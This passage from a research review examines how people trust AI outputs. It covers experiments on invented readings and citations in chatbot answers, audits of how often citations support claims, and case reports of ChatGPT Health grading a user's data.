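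Genuine readings do not necessarily bring people's own estimates closer to a device's either. Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023), in *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, followed 113 people with insomnia symptoms for five weeks. One group saw data from a Fitbit and, in most cases, a headband that records brain activity, and received guidance on why measured sleep can differ from how people perceive their sleep. The other group wore the devices without seeing the data and received general education about sleep. Insomnia became less severe in the first group than in the second, by about half a standard deviation. The gap between people's sleep diaries and the device recordings did not shrink more in the first group than in the second.

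So people with insomnia did not simply adopt the device's numbers, even after weeks of seeing them. The guidance may have contributed by teaching them that such gaps occur. Adopting the numbers would not always have made their estimates more accurate, because Fitbits tend to overestimate how long people with insomnia sleep.

### Personality profiles and investment predictions

Warshaw and colleagues (2015), in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, used KnowMe, a working system that generated profiles of people's personality and values from their Facebook posts or tweets. The participants were 18 volunteers from one business in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*. The researchers gave each participant their profile and then interviewed them.

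Springer and colleagues report that participants often deferred to the profile. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am." Some found its accuracy "eerie" given how little information it had used. Participants could correct the profile but hesitated to, even when they disagreed with it or found it unflattering.

Because KnowMe analyzed real posts, this deference may have been partly justified. A profile can be right about a trait its subject would deny, and interviews cannot show how often that happened. Participants' reluctance to correct the profile, even when they thought they had found an error, is more worrying, because an assistant that saves inferences to memory depends on its users to remove the wrong ones.

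In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) removed any doubt about accuracy by inventing the predictions they gave participants. They asked 238 adults for the time and place of their birth, gave them a short personality test and had them play ten rounds of an investment game, dividing $10,000 of virtual money among options with different levels of risk. Participants then read three predictions about their future investing, which they believed came from astrology, a personality analysis and an AI model.

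The researchers prepared all the predictions beforehand. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who could expect above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and could expect below-average returns.

Participants rated each prediction's validity, meaning how convincing and accurate it seemed, on a seven-point scale. In the researchers' statistical model, a favorable AI prediction had an estimated rating of 5.10 among women with a bachelor's degree, the reference group. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower. The personality analysis scored about the same as AI, which suggests that people did not give AI any special authority.

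Unfavorable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favorable ones, with no significant difference between sources. An unfavorable AI prediction scored about 3.9, just below the midpoint of the scale, so the invented predictions were convincing mainly when they were flattering. Participants may have been rejecting criticism, but some may also have been using evidence, since a person who has just invested cautiously for ten rounds has good reason to doubt that she is impulsive.

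People who believed the AI prediction also tended to believe the other two. Lee and colleagues read this as a sign that trust in AI can resemble superstition, but the three predictions shared the same description of the investor and differed mainly in their opening sentences. Someone who already thought of herself as rational would have agreed with all three, whatever their source. The link with belief in the paranormal is better evidence, because a separate questionnaire measured that belief. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the questionnaire rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid, although this correlation cannot show that one belief causes the other.

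Participants who were more interested in their own investing also gave higher ratings, by 0.27 points for each step on a five-point scale of interest. According to the elaboration likelihood model, personal relevance makes people more critical of weak arguments, so these participants should have given lower ratings. But the predictions contained no real argument or evidence to examine, so careful readers had little to judge them by except their opinion of themselves.

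### Comparisons with genuine and impersonal readings

Few of these experiments can show that people believed the readings because they were about themselves. Springer and colleagues did not ask people to rate the random gauge's readings of a stranger's diary, and Lee and colleagues did not present any prediction as applying to investors in general. If people had rated those just as highly, the explanation would be deference to machines or researchers, regardless of whose data was used. Researchers have made this comparison for personality sketches in studies of the Barnum effect, but rarely in experiments on algorithms and sensors.

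One experiment on genes did include a group that received a reading unrelated to the trait being studied. In *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, researchers told participants that a DNA test had found a high genetic tendency to react to stress, a low one, or a raised risk of diabetes. Nobody had analyzed their DNA, but 64 participants, or 84%, agreed or strongly agreed that someone had. Participants in the high-stress group rated their belief that they had the tendency at 3.0 on average, compared with 1.2 in the diabetes group, who had heard nothing about stress.

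The false result therefore created a belief that hardly anyone would otherwise have held, though the belief was moderate. On the five-step scale the researchers appear to have used, 3 means "somewhat agree", so many people who accepted that the test was real still had reservations about its result. The comparison also doesn't show whether a personal test was necessary, since a statement that most people react strongly to stress might have raised belief too.

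Maaz, Waroquier and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha power increases spontaneously during a neurofeedback session*, asked 60 people to enlarge a circle on a screen with their thoughts. The circle's size followed the participant's own brain activity in real time for half of them, and recordings of other people for the rest. Afterward, the two groups did not differ in how strongly they believed that the feedback had been random, so people could not tell a reading of their own brain from someone else's. They had little to go on, though, because nobody can feel the strength of a particular brain rhythm the way they can feel sad or tired.

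The clearest test of the effect of calling something personalised comes from research on pain. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) built an impressive-looking machine with dials and flashing lights that did nothing to relieve pain. In their main experiment, 85 students and recent graduates gave saliva for a fake genetic test and had a fake skin test. The researchers told one group that they would adjust the machine to the results, and turned its dials accordingly. They told the other group that the tests only checked their eligibility and that the machine worked for people in general. The two explanations were about the same length.

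An assistant who did not know which group each person was in then applied painful heat to the participants' forearms. At first, the researchers secretly lowered the heat whenever the machine was on, so it seemed to work. After that, they kept the heat the same whether it was on or off. People with the "personalized" machine reported 11% less pain when it was on, compared with 3% less in the other group.

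The groups' stated expectations of the machine differed much less. Just before the final test, the personalized group rated the machine's likely effectiveness at 6.7 out of 10 and the other group rated it at 6.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The personal label changed what people reported feeling without clearly changing their stated confidence, so a study that asked only about confidence might have found no effect. Sandra and colleagues suggest that receiving a personalized treatment may have improved people's mood. A better mood could ease pain, but it would not make people more likely to believe a date or a diagnosis.

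## Experiments and audits of citations and other source cues

Most of the false readings described above came with no way to check them. AI assistants, by contrast, usually provide source cues, meaning anything in the interface that indicates where an answer came from, such as a citation, a quoted email or a "based on your data" label. Source cues could reduce excess trust by helping people find errors, or increase it by making answers look better supported than they are. Researchers have found some evidence of both effects, nearly all of it from citations to web pages rather than to a person's own records.

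### Valid and random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number beside the answer, and hovering over it showed the web address. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

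Software added the citations after GPT-4 had written its reply, so none of them was the real source of an answer. The software ran a Google search on the reply's text and cited the top results. Some participants saw these citations, which the researchers called valid. Others saw web addresses picked at random from the searches for other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. The researchers did not score the answers for correctness, but GPT-4 wrote them the same way for every group, so they should have been about equally accurate. Every answer in the citation groups got a citation regardless of its quality, so a citation was no evidence that the answer was right. The rise of about 0.4 points therefore suggests some excess trust.

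According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the paper has no direct test of that claim. In the researchers' statistical model, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. The implied gain from random citations over none is about 0.13 points, probably too small to distinguish from chance. The only direct comparison with uncited answers used random citations that participants had checked. Trust averaged 7.55 for those answers and 7.73 for uncited ones, a difference that was not significant.

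Even the gap in trust between answers with valid and random citations is hard to explain. Participants could not tell the two apart without using the mouse to check a citation, which they did for only about a tenth of cited answers. To lower the overall average by 0.27 points, trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by about 2.7 points, but checked answers with random citations averaged only about 0.6 points less than cited answers in general. Participants also did not trust later answers significantly less after checking a random citation.

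Chance differences between the groups may explain much of the gap. The analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten and some people rate everything highly. If one person's ratings had a correlation of 0.3, an assumed figure, the standard errors should be larger by a factor of:

√(1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 1.9

With that correction, the overall gain from citations would still be significant, but the gap between valid and random ones would not.

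### Trust as the absence of checking

Ding and colleagues based their experiment on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. On this view, a citation should raise trust by letting people check an answer, but the people who do check should be those who trust the answer less. The researchers also drew on social proof, the principle that people look to the behavior of others for guidance. A citation may suggest that someone else supports the answer.

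The results fit the first idea. Participants checked 193 of 1,976 cited answers and rated the ones they checked lower. But they rated answers after having the chance to check, so the experiment cannot show whether doubt led them to look or what they saw made them doubtful. Some checks may also have been accidental. Among people shown five citations, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 shown one, but a passing mouse is also more likely to touch one of five citation numbers than a single one.

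Checking is also an imperfect sign of distrust. A person who trusts her assistant might still open the source email before she cancels a contract, because a mistake would cost her money. Calibration depends on whether people check the answers that are likely to be wrong.

### Broken links and wrong answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested links on a much larger sample. They showed American adults answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines, using text from Google's AI search summaries. The full experiment had 4,927 participants. For the test of links, 785 people saw answers with clickable references and 814 saw the same answers without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and the researchers combined the ratings into one trust score.

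References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Both effects were small but remained significant when the researchers compared them with the differences produced by randomly reshuffling participants among the groups.

Li and Aral then tested whether bad links removed this gain. For each person in the reference group, three of seven answers, chosen at random, contained a link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for these answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that references raise trust even when they are broken or invented. However, they replaced only one reference in each answer. Their result shows that one bad link went largely unnoticed, but it does not show that an answer with only bad links would gain as much trust.

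Two of the nine answers were already faulty when the researchers collected them, so the researchers left the references in those answers unchanged. One was Google's answer to a question about how governments fight inflation. It included policies for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes and raising public spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly increased trust in this answer, even though one of them could have exposed the error. The other answer, about vaccines, gave a narrower age range for a booster than the article it cited, and references did not significantly increase trust in it.

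People shown references spent about six seconds longer per answer, and most of the extra time went to the first three answers. Li and Aral therefore checked whether people noticed a bad link in the first answer they read. They found no sign that it lowered trust in that answer or in later ones.

Votes on real questions also suggest that irrelevant citations can help an answer win. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems and chose the better one. Answers with more citations tended to win, as did longer answers. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. In their statistical model, supporting and irrelevant citations predicted winning almost equally well (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). These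 are correlations, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may have won for other reasons. The votes also don't show whether people believed the answers they chose.

People who ask about research may pay closer attention to citations. *SciArena* (2025), which collected similar votes on scientific questions, reports that users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. They were also less likely to choose an answer if its in-text citations did not match its reference list, which readers can check without opening the sources.

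### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Unlike these studies, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded whether people accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw a reply from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time, and then gave their own answer. Each reply included a paragraph of explanation, three links, both, or neither. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate.

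| What Theta's reply included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was right (1–7) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

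Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and increased agreement with right ones by 6. The increase was not significant by itself, but the two effects differed significantly. When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. When it added sources, they agreed slightly more often when it was right.

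The best format depends on how accurate the assistant is. If Theta is right in a share *a* of cases, and people agree with right answers at rate R and wrong ones at rate W, their own accuracy is:

accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

People got 52.6% right with sources alone and 51.5% with both sources and an explanation when using Theta, which was right 50% of the time. If they had behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, the figures would have been 69.2% and 74.2%. The two formats would lead to equal accuracy with a system that was right about 57% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer from the 90% system would get 90% right, so rejecting correct answers can reduce accuracy more than accepting wrong ones. People would probably learn to trust a more accurate system more, which would change these projections.

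When Theta was wrong, sources raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43, even though they also made people less likely to accept the wrong answer. A study that measured only confidence might have concluded that sources did harm. But sources raised confidence by almost twice as much when Theta was right, so confidence became a slightly better guide to whether an answer was right.

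Opening the links helped, but when Theta was wrong, most people who opened one still answered incorrectly. Those who clicked at least one link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for those who had no links. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in general, in which case opening the links explains less of the difference.

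Visible contradictions also helped people agree with wrong answers less often. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that Brazil had more than two-thirds of the continent's people, then gave its population as 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The broadband answer was wrong but entirely consistent, so readers had no such warning.

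The contents of the sources help explain why this experiment's results differed from the others'. Kim and colleagues used accurate pages, which could correct Theta's mistakes, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when its sources contradicted it. The random addresses and broken links in the other experiments could not correct an answer and could at most show people that its citations were poor.

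### How often people check sources

Readers can use a citation to catch an error only if they look at it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) observed 12 students using nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked the students to judge the accuracy of the answers but did not mention references. The students rarely opened the references, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with assistants whose references were less accurate.

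| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its address | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Moving the mouse over a reference | About 22% with ChatGPT, the highest of nine assistants |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | About 12% with ChatGPT, also the highest |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Clicking at least one link | 25.8% of replies with links |
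| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | Clicking a link | 63.8% |

The last figure comes from an earlier study in which 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to researchers. Being observed probably made them more diligent. In the online experiment, 189 of 308 people never clicked a link and 45 clicked at least one whenever they could, so the average describes few of them well.

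Kim and colleagues' participants did not click links more often when Theta was wrong. When replies had links but no explanation, people clicked 28.2% of the time when Theta was right and 27.9% when it was wrong. With an explanation as well, the rates were 25.0% and 22.1%. Checking a quarter of answers could be enough if people chose the doubtful ones, but these questions were meant to be unfamiliar, so participants had little basis for suspicion. People asking about their own lives might be better at choosing which answers to check.

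In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewing AI answers about scholarly papers rarely noticed invented citation details. One did so by chance, after spotting errors in their own name. When the researchers gave the experts a list of errors to look for, several found invented citations, so they could recognize such errors but had not been looking for them.

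### How often citations support the text

Audits of citations ask two separate questions: whether the source exists, and whether it supports the statement beside it. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing AI research tools, defines two measures of support:

citation accuracy = citations that support their statement / all citations given

citation thoroughness = citations that support their statement / all supporting citations the answer could have given

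In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations support their statements, so its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The answer could have included ten supporting citations but has four, so its thoroughness is 40%.

Recent audits have found that many citations do not fully support the statements they are attached to. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions. An automated checker found that the cited text supported 47.1% of the directly cited statements it could assess. The checker was stricter than human judges, so the researchers corrected for this and estimated that 56.7% were supported, with a 95% range from 45% to 69%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation.

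In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built from unsolved biomedical questions, nearly all the papers cited by most models were real. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Counting partial support would raise the share of supporting citations from 37% to 84%. Results also vary with the test and system. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

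An unsupported statement may still be true. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded. Readers who judge answers by their citations alone would therefore reject some good answers and accept some bad ones.

The number of citations is no better a guide to accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on questions about the news. GPT-5 gave citations in 97.8% of its answers, the second-highest rate, but came fifth in accuracy at 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro cited least often, at 84.7%, and came third in accuracy at 93.7%. Citation rate and accuracy were not significantly correlated across the six models, though six is too few to rule out a correlation. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which tested 14 models as research assistants, found that deeper searching made citations less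 factually accurate, while simpler measures of citation quality stayed about the same. A longer search can therefore produce a report that looks just as well sourced but has less support.

Part of the reason may be how models produce citations. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss traced the process inside a model that answers from retrieved text. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement, so a citation from such a model is not a record of where the statement came from.

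These audits concern public sources. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) is closer to testing answers from a user's own data because the researchers supplied the documents. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's files and cites passages in them, the same kinds of questions about the documents. Of 40 responses, 12 contained at least one statement that the researchers classed as a hallucination. In one, ChatGPT described a possible American ban on TikTok as retaliation for Chinese policy, a motive that was not in the source it cited.

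NotebookLM added claims not found in the supplied documents in 2 of 15 responses, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. The researchers attribute its lower rate to its use of retrieval with explicit citations. With so few responses, the difference could be due to chance, and the three products differ in other ways. Still, the results show that a model can add its own claims even when it has the right documents.

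### Citations to one's own records

No known experiment has compared citations to a user's own email with citations to web pages. The email citations should be easier to check, because the user knows the people and companies they mention. For example, a user who sees a link to an email from the wrong broadband company can reject the answer without opening the email. Similar familiarity helped the expert who spotted an invented citation because their own name was wrong in it.

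A citation to the user's own data may also be less persuasive than a public one. If citations raise trust through social proof, a link to the user's own shopping list should do little, since nobody else has endorsed it. An email from the user's broadband provider is different, because the provider is an authority on its own contracts.

But a citation can only show what a record contains. In the broadband example, the email and the calendar entry would both have supported the text that cited them, and the answer would still have been wrong. If the woman had worked out the calendar date from the same contract, the two records were not independent evidence either. A measure such as citation thoroughness would also have failed to detect the problem if it counted only the records the assistant had found.

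In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the linked pages often contained the fact that would correct Theta's answer. For example, a page about Brazil's population can correct a false claim about it. The March 2025 email could not mention an upgrade that happened the following October. In the earlier four-step example, opening the records exposed misreadings but no other errors, so accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%.

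The same check can therefore justify very different levels of confidence. The invented assistant from earlier gives 80 recorded facts, of which 4 are wrong, and 20 inferences, of which 10 are wrong. Opening the cited record might expose 3 of the wrong facts but only 1 of the wrong inferences.

| Type of statement | Right | Wrong before checking | Wrong after checking | Accuracy of statements that pass the check |
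|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts | 76 | 4 | 1 | 98.7% |
| Inferences | 10 | 10 | 9 | 52.6% |

After checking the assistant's statements against the records, a user can be almost certain of the recorded facts but only slightly more confident in the inferences. If she trusted the inferences as much as the checked facts, she would be overconfident in them by 46 points. She might do this because checking each statement took the same work and each record matched what the assistant had quoted.

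Familiar records might also discourage checking, since a user who recognizes the sender's name may not open the email. Such records could reassure people too easily, as the colored words did in the mood-gauge experiment when the overall reading was wrong. But those words explained a mood score rather than pointing to a stored fact, so the result is only weak evidence of how citations to emails would affect users.

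Bilgic and Mooney (2005) came closer to a direct test in an older experiment with book recommendations. People rated a recommended book after seeing only an explanation for the recommendation, and again after learning about the book itself. A higher first rating means the explanation oversold the book, while matching ratings mean it helped the reader judge the book correctly. One type of explanation listed books the reader had rated highly that had influenced the recommendation, much like a citation to the user's own records.

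Bilgic and Mooney did not find that this explanation significantly helped readers predict their later ratings. The result does not show that the list misled anyone, and a larger experiment might have found a benefit. The experiment also concerned taste, so accuracy could only be judged against the reader's own later opinion. Still, seeing their past ratings, which were recorded facts, did not demonstrably help readers judge an inference about whether they would like a new book.

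## Surveys, interviews and reports from products in use

Reports from people who have connected their own records to a commercial assistant are closer to everyday use than most of the experiments are. They are weaker evidence in other ways, because most describe one person's experience and few record how strongly that person believed the answer. Surveys reach many more people, but they collect opinions of a chatbot in general and do not check its answers.

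### An F for heart health

On 7 January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate part of ChatGPT that could read a user's fitness data and medical records. Later that month Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, gave it ten years of Apple Watch data, with 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. ChatGPT first praised his sleep and activity and advised him to ask his doctor about a rise in his resting heart rate. When he asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, it gave him an F. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran his account, as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

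Fowler was alarmed and went for a run, then sent the report to his doctor. The doctor rejected the grade and said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for another fitness test. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, called the analysis baseless. Fowler also asked ChatGPT whether he deserved to fail. It replied that he didn't, that the grades were a rough reading of device data alone, and that his medical records would allow a more useful score. He connected them and tried again.

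| Assistant and request | Grade |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, watch data only | F |
| ChatGPT, after Fowler linked his medical records | D |
| ChatGPT, same question repeated | F to B |
| Claude, first request | C |
| Claude, same question repeated | C to B− |

Fowler's results cannot show whether the medical records made any difference. The grade changed from F to D, but he had also changed his wording between the first two requests, and the grade later moved by more than that when he simply repeated the question.

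By then ChatGPT could read his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it still relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly takes a treadmill and a mask, and the watch only estimates it. Apple says it has validated its fitness measures, but independent researchers have found that the estimates run low by an average of 13%, enough to make a true value of 40 appear as about 35. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found little evidence on VO2 max but judged heart-rate readings suitable for people who can accept a margin of error.

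ChatGPT also emphasized heart-rate variability, which Topol considered too imprecise to be the main basis for a grade. Even Fowler's resting heart rate was hard to interpret, because it swung sharply whenever he got a new watch. The rise that ChatGPT had told him to discuss with his doctor may have come partly from switching watches.

Other mistakes arose after the data was recorded. In some conversations, ChatGPT lost track of Fowler's age, gender and recent vital signs, or left out blood tests that it could read. Claude gave a less alarming grade but also treated the VO2 max estimate as accurate and marked it D+. Fowler's doctor ordered a test for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease, that neither assistant had suggested. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* suggests the doctor may have ordered it partly for reassurance,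 so the omission is weaker evidence against the assistants than the grades are.

OpenAI told Fowler it could not reproduce such wide swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' outputs naturally vary and that Claude offers general context, not personalized clinical analysis. Both companies said their products were meant for tasks such as preparing for a medical appointment. Both assistants still graded his heart health when he asked, but declined to estimate how long he would live.

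Fowler did find ChatGPT Health useful for charting his data and for narrower questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children. Those answers mostly report recorded facts, whereas a grade for heart health is inferred from many measurements of uneven quality.

### What one user's test can show

Fowler's repeated requests are better evidence about accuracy than the first F. If they all concerned the same heart over the same period, at most one grade could be right, so the share of correct answers could be no higher than the share that gave the most common grade. For example, if ten requests produced two Fs, three Ds, three Cs and two Bs (invented numbers), at most three answers would be right, whichever grade was correct.

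Repeating a question can therefore show users that an assistant is unreliable, even if they do not know the answer. Getting the same answer each time does not mean it is correct. In the broadband example, a search that always missed the upgrade email would produce the same wrong date every time.

One person's test cannot show how often such errors occur. OpenAI now says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. An error that affected one in a million of them would still affect about 300 people a week, enough to produce regular news stories. Fowler also asked for a single letter grade, which reduced a lot of uncertain evidence to one verdict. People who ask about a particular lab result may get much better answers.

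Published cases probably also overrepresent errors that users were already inclined to doubt. A healthy man who receives an F for heart health has much more reason to call his doctor than a man with heart disease who receives a B. Topol warned about this kind of false reassurance. Lee and colleagues found that people were more convinced by invented investment predictions when the predictions were favorable, which suggests the same problem.

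The case also does not measure excess trust. Fowler reacted to the F, but he questioned it and had two doctors check it. He did not say how likely he had thought it was to be correct. There was no grade made without his data to compare it with, because ChatGPT would have had nothing to assess. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data*, but the entry relies on the Post's test and is not a second finding.

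### Favorable accounts and later reports

Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, gave a very different account of ChatGPT Health in the same week. Her daughter, Morgan, has juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels. According to MedCity News, a trial of a new treatment had turned Morgan down because her records also listed ulcerative colitis. She uploaded her records to ChatGPT Health and asked it to find another trial.

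ChatGPT suggested the same one. It said she probably had a different, slower-acting form of colitis, which would not exclude her. It also found a note on an old tonsil biopsy recommending an evaluation for autoimmune disease. Gleason said nobody had noticed the note during the 15 months it took to reach a diagnosis.

Anyone with the file can confirm the biopsy note, but the revised diagnosis is an inference, and MedCity News does not report that Morgan's doctors or the trial confirmed it. It could still be valuable, because the family could take it to a specialist. Gleason recommended using such tools together with a doctor. At the same event, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, called the tools useful but expected patients to end up with something more specific to them than a general chatbot.

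Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) recounts an example from OpenAI executive Fidji Simo. When she was in the hospital with an infection, a junior doctor prescribed a standard antibiotic. ChatGPT, which had her medical history, warned that the drug could reactivate a serious earlier infection. Simo said the doctor was relieved she had spoken up. She was promoting the product and had every reason to choose a favorable story. Still, the warning matched a specific drug to a specific event in her history, which is a narrower task than grading ten years of heart data.

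The Liz Army's *My First 72 Hours With OpenAI's New Health GPT* describes how a woman with brain cancer connected Apple Health and her hospital account to ChatGPT. The Apple data came through well, but the hospital connection supplied only her name and date of birth, with no diagnoses, allergies or medications. When she asked about her existing conditions, ChatGPT reported none.

She could see at once that this was wrong. An empty allergy list would be more dangerous, because it could mean either that the patient has no allergies or that the list failed to transfer. A user who had seen her fitness data load correctly might assume that her hospital records had loaded too.

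Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)* reported another error in July 2026. The journalist, Amanda Caswell, could also tell from her own knowledge that she wasn't pregnant. The error counts as a failure of own-data grounding only if her connected records contributed to it.

### What OpenAI warns users about

Fowler's results may not describe the current product. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026) reports that the company opened the feature to adults across the United States and moved it to newer models. Every model in the GPT-5.6 family outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks. Physicians tested the product with connected data before its release, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures for answers drawn from users' records. No published repeat of Fowler's test on this version is known.

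OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and that connected information may be incomplete or out of date. For example, a medication may still be listed after the patient stops taking it. The company advises users to tell ChatGPT about changes and to check important details against the original source. In the medication example, only telling ChatGPT would help, because the original source is itself out of date. After connecting an account, users can also review their conditions and medications, remove old entries and add missing ones.

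The July version can use health data in any conversation, such as one about where to eat. OpenAI made this change after finding that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated section. This could improve answers when someone has a food allergy, but it also creates more chances to apply a personal detail where it is irrelevant.

By default, ChatGPT asks permission before using connected records in a reply. The request protects privacy and also serves as a source cue, because the user can see from it that the answer may depend on her records. A user who chooses "always allow" no longer sees the request.

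### Felt personalization and trust

People who feel that a chatbot knows them tend to trust it more. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* surveyed 1,343 people in seven Western countries who had used chatbots for emotional support. Participants rated on five-point scales whether the chatbot adapted to their preferences, remembered relevant details and customized its suggestions. They also rated whether they trusted its information or support, found its information credible, thought it honest about its limits and trusted it overall.

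In the researchers' statistical model, people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived personalization scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on trust, with their other ratings held equal. The figure was 0.49 for privacy and 0.15 for how human the chatbot seemed. The privacy result is partly due to the survey's wording, since one of the privacy statements was about trusting the chatbot with sensitive information. The link between personalization and trust was strongest in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and was not statistically significant in the United Kingdom and the United States.

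Such a link has several possible explanations. Only some imply that adding personal data would raise trust, and only one implies that the extra trust is undeserved.

| Possible explanation | Would adding personalization raise trust? | Would the extra trust be excess trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization makes answers more accurate, and users notice | Yes | No, if belief rises only as much as accuracy |
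| Personalization makes answers seem more accurate than they are | Yes | Yes |
| People who already trust a chatbot tell it more, so it has more to remember | No | There is no extra trust |
| People who like a chatbot rate everything about it highly | No | There is no extra trust |

The survey gives some support to the last explanation. The estimated correlation was at least 0.61 between every pair of the seven qualities measured, even between perceived bias and how often people used the chatbot. A general attitude could produce much of this pattern. Suppose that liking for the chatbot had a correlation of 0.85 with felt personalization and 0.85 with trust, and that neither of these affected the other. They would still be correlated with each other:

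0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

The survey's estimate for that pair was 0.75. A habit of agreeing with statements would have a similar effect, because most of the statements favored the chatbot. The researchers' model reduces this problem by adjusting for the other ratings, but it cannot remove the effect of an attitude that those ratings only partly capture.

Assigning personalization at random rules out the last two explanations. When Akbulut and colleagues did this in their five-day experiment, memory did not detectably raise ratings of the assistant's competence. The survey's finding could still hold for emotional support, where being remembered may matter more than in ordinary advice. But the survey's researchers questioned each person only once and did not measure whether the chatbots' information was correct, so they could not test whether people trusted the chatbots too much.

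Trust did not significantly predict how often people without a college degree, or people aged 45 or over, used chatbots for support. Perceived benefits, such as having someone to turn to at any hour, predicted use much better.

### Accepting errors for a more personal answer

Some people say they would accept a less accurate source if it felt more personal. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 people in the United States who used Google daily. Of these, 113 also used ChatGPT daily, and 60 used it weekly or monthly. Participants rated three statements, each giving a different reason for preferring ChatGPT for finding information even if it was sometimes wrong or misleading.

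| Reason for preferring ChatGPT despite errors | Daily users of both (1–5) | Daily users of Google only (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
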